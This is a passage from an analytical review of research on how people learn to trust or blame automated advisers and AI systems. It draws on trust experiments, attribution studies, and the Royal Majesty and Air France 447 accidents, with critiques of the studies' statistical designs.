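Uncertainty about the pattern of customer demand may have made blaming demand a reasonable guess, but it cannot fully explain the swings in orders. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, tested the game with players who all knew the distribution from which it drew customer demand. They also removed the usual operational reasons for orders to fluctuate, and the swings persisted.

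People who adjust automatic controllers face delays similar to those in the beer game, although the game has no automated adviser. A caretaker's heating system, for example, might take three hours to warm a building. At eight o'clock the offices are cold, so he raises the setting. At nine they are still cold, so he raises it again, and by noon they are too hot. If he forgets how long the heating takes, he may conclude that the controller is erratic, even though it has followed every instruction.

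The cause of a delay can also be hard to identify. A fire chief sends a crew to a forest fire, and an hour later his map still shows the fire burning. The crew may have set off late, they may be fighting a fire that takes hours to put out, or they may have put it out and not yet reported back. The map looks the same in all three cases, but he should send help if the crew is overwhelmed and do nothing if the report is late.

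Researchers disagree about how much practice helps in tasks like these. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, a 1993 study of simulated software projects, began from earlier findings that seeing outcomes did not improve people's performance. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, later found that people improved significantly at the beer game with repeated play. But people's scores can improve without their beliefs becoming more accurate. The shopkeeper could steady her stock by ordering more cautiously and still think her customers were unpredictable.

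### Fourteen recommendations and one score

When several machines give advice, each result has even more possible causes. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this in a naval game with two AI advisers. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covered 26 of them. Each participant played two practice games, then six that counted.

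The player commanded five aircraft and had to protect one carrier while attacking another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, two automated advisers recommended how many aircraft to send, one for defense and the other for attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. Each adviser was trained by trial and error in simulated games and received information only about its own half of the battle. Half the players were also shown each adviser's confidence level.

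The final score reflected the damage to each carrier, so a single number could combine the effects of up to 14 recommendations. Suppose a player follows all 14, each is equally likely to be good or bad, and she wins if at least eight are good. A win raises the chance that any particular recommendation was good from 50 per cent to only 63 per cent. If a single recommendation had decided the game, a win would have proved that it was good.

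Launched aircraft lasted at most two minutes and could not fly again, while enemy aircraft stayed until someone destroyed them. A player who launched all her aircraft at once could therefore run out while enemies were still attacking. Parakh and Feigh gave each game one of six labels, based on how the player divided the aircraft and when she sent them to defend.

| Label | What the player did |
|---|---|
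| S-0 | Favoured attack |
| S-1 | Balanced the two, and sent defenders late and gradually |
| S-2 | Balanced the two, and sent defenders either late in a batch or immediately but gradually |
| S-3 | Balanced the two, and sent defenders immediately in a batch |
| S-4 | Favoured defence |
| S-5 | Sent defenders when there were no enemies to fight |

They also recorded whether players with a balanced strategy attacked early or late. The advisers favoured an immediate defence and an early attack. Games with a late, gradual defence scored highest, so players could do better by overriding the defensive adviser at the right moments.

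Parakh and Feigh compared what players did after good games, which ended with a displayed score of at least 1, and after bad games, which ended with 0. They reported that players who had favoured attack, or had defended immediately in a batch, often changed strategy after a bad game, while players who had favoured defence mostly kept doing so. The first two groups changed less after good games.

Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not reliable when the analysis included smaller losses and wins. Many players who kept the same overall strategy switched from an early attack to a late one after a bad game. Parakh and Feigh concluded that these players had changed the wrong decision, because the timing of defence affected the score more than the timing of attack. They attributed the mistake to delayed feedback and argued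 that having two advisers made it worse.

The experiment could not test whether delay was responsible, because every player had the same feedback. It had no group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, and none with only one adviser. Some feedback was also immediate, since both sides' scores were on the screen throughout the game and players could see every aircraft and its health.

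The order of the games makes the comparison harder to interpret. Hard games tended to end badly and easy ones well, and the next game was always easier after a hard one and harder after an easy one. Some of the changes in strategy may therefore have been reactions to the enemies in the new game. The researchers also used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the rest.

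The best defence is also uncertain. Parakh and Feigh identified the late, gradual defence as the best from players' scores, but acknowledged that they had no proof it was optimal. Their published estimates and standard errors imply that the analysis of strategy changes included only about three games with that defence. Those games all went well, but they are very little evidence that the strategy was the best.

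The same arithmetic casts doubt on the statistical test of switching. It implies about 122 pairs of consecutive games, out of a possible 130, so the counts seem to include players who did not change strategy. If so, a strategy could appear to produce more switching only because more games had started with it.

The implied counts support a different conclusion from the paper's about when to attack. In the larger of the two analyses, about 16 of the 24 games with an early attack had gone badly, compared with 6 of the 23 with a late attack. These figures are not adjusted for difficulty, so they do not prove that attacking late was better. But a player who had noticed the pattern would have had good reason to delay her attack after a defeat.

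A player's moves alone cannot show whether she is holding back her attack because she blames the attacking adviser, wants aircraft in reserve, or has decided to be careful. After every game, players rated their trust in each adviser and described any advice they thought would have hurt them. These answers might have helped to distinguish between such reasons, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyse them.

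The study still offers modest evidence that players become more cautious after a heavy defeat, and its design shows that people can learn little about any single piece of advice from a final score. An experiment could test whether delay leads people to correct the wrong things by randomly assigning players to see the estimated effect of each decision either immediately or at the end of the game. Both groups could then be asked which recommendations had hurt their score the most.

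### Feedback the next day

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the defence company Thales and the French engineering school IMT Atlantique in which 53 volunteers looked for soldiers in photographs. They judged 30 images in each of five sessions, with two days between sessions. For each image, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation for five seconds, and gave a final answer. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 at the start of each session and after every ten images.

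The day after each session, all three groups saw how their score compared with the best and worst participants' scores. One group also saw separate scores for their initial answers, the AI and their final decisions. Another also saw six of the images again, with the correct answers and an explanation of the AI's judgement. The third group saw only the comparison. The first group could therefore learn how often the AI was right, and the second could get a few clues about where it failed.

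Fer and colleagues then trained several statistical models to predict the trust ratings. They left out the first session, in which ratings varied much more than in later ones. An improved version of their best model accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the remaining ratings. Removing each participant's initial trust rating from the model reduced this figure to 52 per cent, the largest drop for any variable. Removing the participant's identity reduced it to 61 per cent. Removing the running totals that compared the AI's errors with the participant's slightly improved the predictions.

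The model cannot show that people ignored late feedback and stuck to their first impressions. If one person tends to answer 6 and another 3, their first ratings will help predict their later ones even if both learn from every session. The feedback totals were also zero for everyone who had not received that kind of feedback. Fer and colleagues suggested this was why the totals did not help predict later ratings, and planned to model each group separately.

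Like the naval game study, this one had no group with immediate feedback, so it cannot show what difference the delay made. It measured trust and did not report whether participants' beliefs about the AI became more accurate.

Fer and colleagues cited research on education in which immediate feedback helped people with new material, while delayed feedback was better for long-term memory. But a pupil who gets a marked test back a week late can still see which answer each mark belongs to, and doesn't have to work out the connection or choose between competing causes. The participants who saw six images again had this advantage for those images, while a planner whose pump fails after six months has to work out the connection herself.

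### AI agents that work for hours

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision and can make many decisions before their user sees a result. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, suggested that such systems may make it harder for people to form accurate mental models, but presented no experiment. One of its examples is a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read certain private files. She may send sensitive data to another company without realising it, so she might never receive feedback that corrects her.

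Even when users can see the result, it can mislead them about the steps behind it. Suppose an agent completes a job only if all 50 steps go right, and each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of success. It will fail on about 40 per cent of jobs. A user who sees only finished jobs may think the agent is careless at everything, although it gets only one step in a hundred wrong on average. If she could look through the steps of a failed job, she might find the one that went wrong and see that the agent had followed her instructions exactly.

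## Deciding whether the machine, the person or the situation was at fault

When an AI agent fails at a job, its user has to decide whether the agent made a mistake, her instructions were unclear, or the job was impossible. Psychologists call this causal attribution. If she blames the agent for an impossible job, she may stop giving it work that it could do well. If she blames her instructions for the agent's mistake, she will rewrite them and get the same mistake again.

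### Comparing results with and without the machine

One way to judge whether a machine causes failures is to compare how often things go wrong with it and without it. The difference between these rates is the contingency:

contingency = failure rate with the machine − failure rate without it

A positive contingency means that failures are more common with the machine, which makes the machine look like their cause.

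Suppose the owner of a translation agency gives some documents to a translation program and the rest to a staff translator. She counts a document as a failure if the client sends it back. The translator dislikes technical manuals, so most of the hard documents go to the program. After a month, the owner's records look like this.

| | Hard documents sent back | Easy documents sent back | All documents sent back |
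|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 24 of 80 (30 per cent) | 1 of 20 (5 per cent) | 25 of 100 (25 per cent) |
| Translator | 8 of 20 (40 per cent) | 8 of 80 (10 per cent) | 16 of 100 (16 per cent) |

The program does better than the translator on both hard and easy documents. Its overall record is worse only because it handled four times as many hard documents. The resulting contingency of 25 − 16, or 9 percentage points, makes the program seem to be causing failures. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

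If the owner trusted the overall figures and gave all 200 documents to the translator, she could expect 50 failures instead of the 41 she had. If she gave them all to the program, she could expect 35. Another year of records would not correct her mistake, because the program would still get the hard documents and she would only become more certain that it was worse.

The opposite mix is common in workplaces where, as Bainbridge described, people get the tasks that designers could not automate. If the program had handled 20 hard documents and 80 easy ones, and the translator the reverse, the program would have failed on 10 per cent and the translator on 34 per cent. If each had handled as many hard documents as easy ones, the figures would have been 17.5 and 25 per cent. The uneven mix would therefore have widened the gap from 7.5 points to 24, and the owner might have decided that her translator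 was incompetent.

She can avoid both mistakes by comparing results separately for hard and easy documents, but she has to decide which are hard before she sees the results. If she calls a document hard because the client sent it back, she can excuse any failure. The documents may also differ in ways she has not recorded, such as how soon the client needs them. For a month she could toss a coin to decide who translates each one, which would even out such differences on average, though an airline couldn't use this method to decide whether a pilot or the autopilot flies through a storm.

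### When both were at fault

In many jobs a machine and a person work on the same case, so neither is solely responsible for a failure. Suppose software marks possible tumours on scans and a radiologist then checks every scan. The software misses 10 per cent of tumours, and the radiologist misses 20 per cent of those, so both miss 2 per cent of all tumours. Either could have prevented any of these failures by spotting the tumour. Halving either one's miss rate would halve the number of tumours that both miss, so there is no way to calculate which one was at fault.

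A person's formal role can also make her seem more influential than she is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested a mathematical model of how far a person aided by a classification system is causally responsible for the result. The model implies that her share of the responsibility will be small when the system is far more capable than she is, even if she officially has a major role. For example, a clerk who is right 70 per cent of the time and has to approve the output of a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will usually do best to approve everything, so she will change hardly any of the decisions she signs.

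People often treat blame as if there were a fixed amount to share out. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of how people blame humans and autonomous machines. In the first two, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the third, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

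Dividing blame in this way may be reasonable when deciding who should pay compensation, but it can distort a mental model. A hospital manager who learns that the radiologist was exhausted may blame the software less for a missed tumour. But the software missed the tumour before the radiologist saw the scan, so her exhaustion does not weaken the miss as evidence of what the software can detect.

### Taking credit and passing blame

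People often credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on something else, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. Brown, Houghton and colleagues (2014), in *The attribution of success when using navigation aids*, looked for it in a survey of 113 people. They asked each person to describe a memorable journey, which navigation methods they used, how well the journey went and why.

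People who described a complete success tended to credit their own ability. Those who described a disaster tended to blame the navigation aid, and those who described annoying delays tended to blame other circumstances, such as bad luck.

The pattern reversed when the same people judged others. They read short stories about someone finding the way to a pub with a satellite navigation system, a website or a paper map. On a seven-point scale, they rated the aid's role in the outcome about 1.6 points higher when the traveller arrived on time than when the traveller arrived late or got lost. They attributed the outcome slightly more to the traveller's skill when the traveller was late than when they were on time.

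Participants also attributed outcomes more to skill and less to the aid when the traveller used a paper map rather than satellite navigation. This seems sensible, because someone reading a map has to do more of the navigating.

The evidence about people's own journeys is fairly weak. Only nine people described a disaster, and the researchers' categories overlapped. For example, they counted a comment blaming a Garmin navigation device under external factors, although they had a separate category for navigation aids. They also had no record of the journeys, so they could not tell whether anyone had blamed the wrong thing.

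People may also blame the machine because of what they already believe about it, without any need to protect their self-esteem. Suppose a driver thinks that she makes a mistake on 5 per cent of journeys and her satellite navigation on 15 per cent, that these mistakes are independent, and that either one makes her late. When she is late and does not know why, by her own figures there is a 78 per cent chance that the device made a mistake and a 26 per cent chance that she did. These add up to more than 100 per cent because both may have made a mistake.

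But if she has the two error rates the wrong way round, she will still blame the device for most of her late arrivals. If she then counts each one as another failure by the device, her opinion of it will get even worse because of evidence that her own mistaken belief produced.

People do not consistently hold either humans or AI more responsible. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about good and bad outcomes of decisions that a person and an AI system had made together. Overall, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible. But Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a harmful scenario in which observers judged that the human had done much more than the AI to cause the harm and deserved much more of the blame.

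These results concern responsibility, which differs from reliability. Someone can hold an AI system responsible for an excellent restaurant recommendation, or blame a driver for a crash and still conclude that the car's brakes were defective. To learn how an outcome changed a person's mental model, researchers would also have to ask what the person expected the machine to do next time.

### One faulty aid among several

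An operator who correctly blames a machine still has to decide how much of it to distrust. If a car's adaptive cruise control fails, for example, the driver may lose trust only in the cruise control or also in the car's other automated systems. Researchers call the first pattern component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) stated that it was unresolved whether people distinguish between such systems or treat them as one.

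Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found signs of system-wide trust. In their experiment, 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate instead of judging each one separately.

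With only two gauges, a faulty aid made up half the system, so later experiments used more. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, reported that the effect also appeared with four gauges and with eight. In the eight-gauge experiment, only one aid was ever unreliable, and its false alarms reduced trust in the others more than its misses did.

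Rice and colleagues also tested the effect by asking 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screens. Another 120 people imagined a rental car, and some read that its low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. Rice and colleagues concluded that in both studies distrust had spread from the failed device to the others.

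Their main statistical test cannot establish this, because it averaged trust across all five devices. A three-point fall in trust in the oxygen masks alone would have lowered that average by 0.6 points. They reported no separate test for the four devices that had not failed. The gauge experiments are better evidence because their participants had real experience of the other aids.

In both imagined scenarios, people who said they felt more negative when automation fails had lost more trust in the other devices. These feelings explained 21 per cent of the variation in lost trust in the flight study and 18 per cent in the car study. But participants were asked about their feelings after reading about the failure and rating the devices, so the scenario may have influenced both answers.

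When one device fails, it is reasonable to distrust others that may share the cause of the failure. Suppose a driver thinks that 10 per cent of rental cars are badly maintained. Each device has a 30 per cent chance of being faulty in a badly maintained car and a 2 per cent chance in a well-maintained one. Before she finds any faults, she should put the chance of faulty antilock brakes at about 5 per cent. If the low-fuel light turns out to be faulty, the chance that the car is badly maintained rises to about 63 per cent, and the chance of faulty brakes to about 20 per cent. She then has good reason to test the brakes, even though the fuel light does not affect them.

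If the light had failed because of a design defect in every car of that model, the driver would have learned nothing about how well the rental company maintains its cars. She might have reason to suspect other parts by the same designer, but not brakes designed by someone else. Before she generalises from one device to another, she needs to ask whether they share a supplier, a sensor, a power source or a mechanic.

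In the gauge experiments, each aid's reliability was independent of the others'. Participants could not know this at the start, so it was reasonable to start with some suspicion of every aid. But direct experience should soon have outweighed that suspicion. If a faulty aid leads someone to expect 70 per cent reliability from a sound one, and she gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed outcomes, 90 successes in a row will raise her estimate to 97 per cent under the Beta-Bernoulli rule. To update this way, she must remember which aid produced each outcome, and that may be difficult while she is also flying a simulated drone.

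### When two machines disagree

When two machines contradict each other, the operator learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Narayanan and Feigh studied this problem in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* with 80 people who played managers of a disaster-relief team. In each of 12 rounds, they placed food and a generator on a map of a storm-damaged city. One AI agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator.

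Each agent also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a single map. Each agent was right half the time. For half the participants, the two agents' maps were always identical, and both were wrong in six rounds. For the other half, the maps conflicted, so participants had to work out which one was correct. In each half, 20 people received a briefing about the inconsistency between agents and its effect on the maps, and 20 did not.

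Participants with conflicting maps thought the food agent made mistakes more often if they had not been briefed. Narayanan and Feigh suggested that people who lack an explanation for a conflict may judge two equally good agents differently. But their test compared the two groups' opinions of the food agent, so it didn't show whether either group judged the two agents differently. Participants rated each agent on seven qualities, which gave 14 comparisons between the groups. If the briefing had made no difference to any of the ratings and the ratings were independent, there would still have been about an even chance of at least one result this clear.

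The unbriefed participants with conflicting maps also scored higher on average (p < 0.01). They spent longer on each decision and consulted more of the available information. Narayanan and Feigh thought the unexplained conflict had made these participants more vigilant, while the briefing had given the others an "illusion of understanding" that faded with practice.

The briefed participants improved by about 1.0 percentage point a round over the 12 rounds, compared with 0.6 for the unbriefed ones, but both figures were too uncertain to show that the briefed group was improving faster. After every round, participants saw separate scores for the food and the generator. This should have made it easier to judge each agent than in Parakh and Feigh's naval game, where the final score combined everything.

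### Machines that change what they are doing

Many automated systems have several modes and respond differently in each. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a system is in one mode but it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something she expected. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation in the 1990s, showed how the two are connected. Cockpit systems had acquired many modes and could switch between them without a direct command from the pilot, so pilots had to keep track of changes they had not made.

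Suppose a driver is using cruise control that slows the car when it catches up with other traffic. She touches the brake at a junction, which switches the system off, and a small green symbol disappears from the dashboard. Ten minutes later she catches up with a lorry and the car doesn't slow down. She brakes hard and decides that the sensor cannot detect lorries. She has learned a false error boundary because she didn't realise the system was off.

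Norman blamed such problems on poor feedback and thought that automation was at an awkward intermediate level. It could take over from people in normal conditions but could not handle every abnormal one, and it gave them too little feedback to take over when it failed. A less capable system would have kept people involved, and a more capable one could have dealt with the problem itself.

### The Royal Majesty

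The grounding of the Royal Majesty, which Lee and See used as an example of overtrust, began with a change of mode. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the antenna cable on the ship's satellite navigation receiver had come loose within about an hour of departure.

Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. A brief alarm sounded, and the abbreviations "DR" and "SOL" appeared on the receiver's small screen. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions because its designers had not made it check whether those positions came from satellites.

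Dead reckoning did not account for the wind and currents pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted steadily away from its planned route while the bridge displays showed it on course. It ended up about 17 miles from its supposed position, an average of only about half a mile for each hour without a satellite signal.

The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took these positions from the same receiver the autopilot used, so the plots agreed with the autopilot however far the ship had drifted. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge could have revealed the error, but the officers did not compare its positions with the receiver's.

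On the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar about where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to Boston's shipping lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was a different one. A later officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. The ship ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours after leaving port, and nobody was hurt. Lee and See wrote that the ship had been off course for 24 hours, but it had been without satellite positions for more than 33 hours when it ran aground.

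Investigators could establish the physical facts of the loose cable, the change of mode and the ship's true position, but they had to rely mainly on interviews to learn what the officers had believed. The officer who missed the buoy explained that the receiver had shown the ship on its track and that the radar might not have picked up the buoy.

His explanation would have been reasonable if the receiver had been working normally. Suppose he thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the displayed position was badly wrong, and that radar failed to show one buoy in twenty. Not seeing the buoy on radar would then have raised the chance of a wrong position to only about 2 per cent. This calculation does not excuse telling the captain that he had seen the buoy, and it cannot prove what he was thinking, since he gave the explanation after the accident and had reason to defend himself.

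The Board cited the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's training and the design of the bridge equipment as causes. The accident supports Norman's argument, because the receiver displayed the information the officers needed, but in a place where they could easily miss it.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later it was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that aircraft use to measure airspeed.

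A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The aircraft's computers normally prevented stalls, but when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which in this case lacked that protection. BEA, France's civil aviation investigator, describes what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

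| Time | Aircraft and warnings | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The stall warning sounds briefly twice. | The co-pilot who is flying takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The displayed airspeeds are wrong. | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. | The flying co-pilot selects the highest thrust setting and keeps raising the nose. |
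| About 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain has just returned. |
| About 2:12:17 | The nose drops, and the warning starts again. | The flying co-pilot has pushed the nose down. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | |

The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. By then the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the measured airspeed rose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. It stopped again when he raised the nose.

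During this part of the flight, the warning tended to sound after he took the right action and stop after he took the wrong one. Someone who didn't know about the 60-knot limit could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. As with the translation program, the simple comparison was misleading because it left out a factor that affected the result, in this case whether the computers had a valid reading.

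The BEA found that the co-pilot appeared to have responded to the restarted warning by raising the nose at least twice. But the misleading warning cannot explain how the stall began. Before it became misleading, the warning had sounded continuously and correctly for 54 seconds while he kept raising the nose. The investigators thought it was probably too late to regain control by the time the aircraft had slowed enough for the warning to mislead him.

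Investigators established most of the signals and control movements from the flight recorders, which stored about 1,300 types of data and two hours of cockpit sound. The recorders did not store the airspeed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the co-pilot who was flying, so investigators could only calculate that it had been wrong for at most 61 seconds.

The crew's beliefs are much less certain, because none of them survived. The co-pilot may have thought that lowering the nose triggered the warning, but the recorded movements would look the same if he had dismissed the warning as false and raised the nose for another reason. BEA noted that crews in earlier incidents had tended to treat brief stall warnings as spurious. It also wrote that the risk of flying too fast was prominent in the co-pilot's mind, and attributed this to pilots' theoretical training.

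Another possible influence was the flight director, a pair of green bars that show pilots which way to steer. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, which may have made them seem trustworthy whenever they were visible. BEA suggested that the bars may have been directing the co-pilot to do the opposite of what a stall required.

The Flight Safety Foundation later wrote that the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed. Both explanations are plausible, but the recordings do not rule out others. BEA wrote in one passage that the repeated starts and stops of the warning had "certainly contributed" to the captain's confusion, but in another only that they may have contributed.

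The captain had even less information than the co-pilots. He returned almost as the warning stopped, when the aircraft was still close to its cruising altitude. He had not seen the events that led to this situation, and the co-pilots could not explain them to him. The aircraft was falling fast, but its engines were near full power and its nose was slightly up, which could have suggested a climb. BEA inferred from what he said next that he was judging the situation by the nose angle and engine power and did not recognise the stall.

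Norman's argument explains part of this accident. The computers had detected that the airspeed measurements were inconsistent, but they did not display a message saying so. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting and the change to alternate law, in messages that rapidly replaced one another on the screen. The controls gave less feedback than those of a conventional aircraft, because in alternate law the aircraft could slow into a stall without the pilot pulling back on the stick.

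But the crew also had a correct stall warning for almost a minute and did not act on it. The co-pilots had never practised flying manually at high altitude, and they had practised responding to stalls only at low altitude, when they expected the warning. The autopilot normally flies a modern airliner at high altitude, and BEA wrote that training had not made up for the lack of manual flying there. Better messages might have helped the crew identify the airspeed problem, but the crew would still have had to fly the aircraft by hand in conditions they had never practised.

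## How experiments reveal what operators believe

Investigators of the Air France 447 crash could reconstruct how the co-pilot moved the controls but could only infer what he believed. Experimenters, by contrast, decide when the machine fails, so they know its true state, and they can ask participants what they think during the task. But answers and actions are only indirect evidence of a mental model, and different ways of collecting that evidence can suggest different mental models for the same person.

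### Three kinds of task

In a simulated control room, participants supervise a process, often alongside another task, while automation raises alarms or adjusts the controls. The chemical-plant and gauge experiments worked this way. Researchers can vary how often the automation fails, whether it misses faults or raises false alarms, whether participants can check the raw data, and how busy they are. The design resembles many real jobs, but researchers must infer participants' beliefs from their actions unless they interrupt the simulation to ask.

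In an adviser task, such as Yang and colleagues' memory test, a person answers a question, sees the machine's answer and can then revise her own. Her first answer shows what she would have done alone. If she guesses that a crowd contains 100 people, the machine says 140 and she settles on 120, she has moved halfway towards the machine's answer. Researchers can control how accurate the machine is and which cases it gets wrong. They can reveal the correct answer after every case, after some or never, and could make that feedback wrong at a known rate. When the machine agrees with her first answer, though, her final answer doesn't show whether she would have followed the machine if it had disagreed.

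In a multi-step game, such as the beer game or the naval game, each decision changes the situation the player faces next. Researchers can delay the outcome or combine many decisions into a single score. But players who choose differently soon face different situations, so two people with the same adviser may see quite different evidence about the adviser.

### Separating delay from ambiguity

The naval game could not show what difference delay makes. To show this, an experiment should vary delay and ambiguity separately. Suppose two advisers each make one recommendation per round for seven rounds, and nobody can see the outcomes until the experimenter reveals them. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to four groups.

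| When results appear | Separate result for each adviser | One result for both advisers |
|---|---|---|
| After each round | Immediate and clear (control group) | Immediate but ambiguous |
| After the last round | Late but clear | Late and ambiguous |

Participants given a combined result would learn how many of the two recommendations were right, but not which. The late groups would see the same seven results as the others, labelled by round, because seeing only a final total would make their feedback more ambiguous as well as later. The advisers would make the same mistakes in the same rounds for everyone. At the end, participants would estimate how often each adviser had been right.

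Suppose these estimates were off by an average of 8 percentage points in the control group, 12 with late but clear feedback, 15 with immediate but ambiguous feedback, and 25 with feedback that was both late and ambiguous. Delay would add 4 points to the error when feedback was clear and 10 when it was ambiguous. A researcher who tested only people with late and ambiguous feedback would find the 25-point error but could not tell what caused it.

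### Asking people what they believe

The quickest way to find out what operators believe about a machine is to ask them how often it is right. Researchers can compare the answer with the machine's actual reliability and ask again after every case. But a single figure doesn't show which cases an operator expects the machine to get wrong, and she can give the same figure even after her belief has changed.

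People may also use only a few levels of a rating scale. In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023), untrained users rated an AI system's performance on a map-based task. Their ratings were generally fairly accurate, especially when performance was all or nothing, but they tended to sort performance into a few levels. Walsh and Feigh called this a binary bias and warned that people might come to see such systems as simply good or bad. Ratings alone cannot show whether users actually thought about performance in these categories or just used them to answer.

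In a prediction test, operators say what the machine will do in particular cases, which can show whether they know the error boundary even if they can't put it into words. Their scores also depend on which cases are chosen. Suppose a postal clerk predicts how a scanning program will read 100 handwritten envelopes, and the program reads 90 correctly. If she can read them all herself and always predicts the correct address, she will score 90 per cent without knowing anything about when the program fails. If the program read 50 correctly and misread the other 50, she would score only 50 per cent this way.

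Even a perfect score for predicting failures would not show why the operator expected them. She might correctly predict that the system will fail on letters from one office but blame the handwriting, when the cause is glossy paper.

To find out about causes, researchers ask people to explain or draw how a system works. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reported that researchers typically use structured interviews or question people about their thoughts during another task. These methods can uncover beliefs that nobody thought to ask about, such as the chess players' suspicions about their partner's motives. But people may invent an explanation because someone has asked for one, and explaining a machine may change how they think about it. A crude drawing may also mean only that the person draws badly.

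### Why reliance does not reveal a belief

Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argued that researchers can study players' mental models using records of how they play a game, as well as what they say. Collecting these records is easy and doesn't interrupt the task, but people with the same belief can behave differently.

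Suppose an operator can either use a machine's answer or work out her own. She believes that the machine is right with probability r and that she would be right with probability s. Working out an answer costs her c in time and effort, and a wrong answer costs L. On average, using the machine will cost her (1 − r)L and working alone will cost (1 − s)L + c. If she wants the lower cost, she will use the machine when

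r > s − c/L

In the table below, she always believes that the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, so r is 0.80.

| Situation | s | c | L | Uses the machine if r is above | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of herself | 0.75 | £0 | £100 | 0.75 | Machine |
| Sure of herself | 0.90 | £0 | £100 | 0.90 | Herself |
| Sure of herself but busy | 0.90 | £15 | £100 | 0.75 | Machine |
| Sure of herself and busy, with more at stake | 0.90 | £15 | £1,000 | 0.885 | Herself |

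Someone who saw only her choices might think she had changed her mind about the machine three times. Researchers could estimate her belief more closely by measuring her self-confidence separately and then varying the disadvantages of working alone until she switched. Even then, they would have to assume that she weighs these disadvantages when she chooses, rather than following a rule or habit.

Patterns across many choices contain more information, but researchers still have to interpret them. Walsh and Feigh inferred the strategies people used to make decisions on maps of Chicago and Houston, then trained a program to distinguish analytic decision-makers from people who took shortcuts. The program used only behaviour and matched the researchers' labels in about 92 per cent of cases for Chicago and 81 per cent for Houston. But the researchers had also derived those labels from behaviour,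 so the match doesn't show what people were thinking. The strategy labels in the naval game have the same weakness.

### How people rate an AI and an equally accurate person

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, avoided this problem by studying participants' beliefs without giving them any advice to rely on. The 203 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. They could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accurately estimating the scores of that person or system.

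The researchers chose language models that closely matched the human players' accuracy on each topic. The high-accuracy humans and AI both averaged 78 per cent, and the low-accuracy humans and AI both averaged 44 per cent. Two-thirds of the participants saw their own actual score and the other player's after each set, while the rest received no feedback.

Without feedback, participants rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves on average, and other people 0.8 points above. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the last set, they still rated the high-accuracy AI about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans, and the low-accuracy AI about 0.2 points above.

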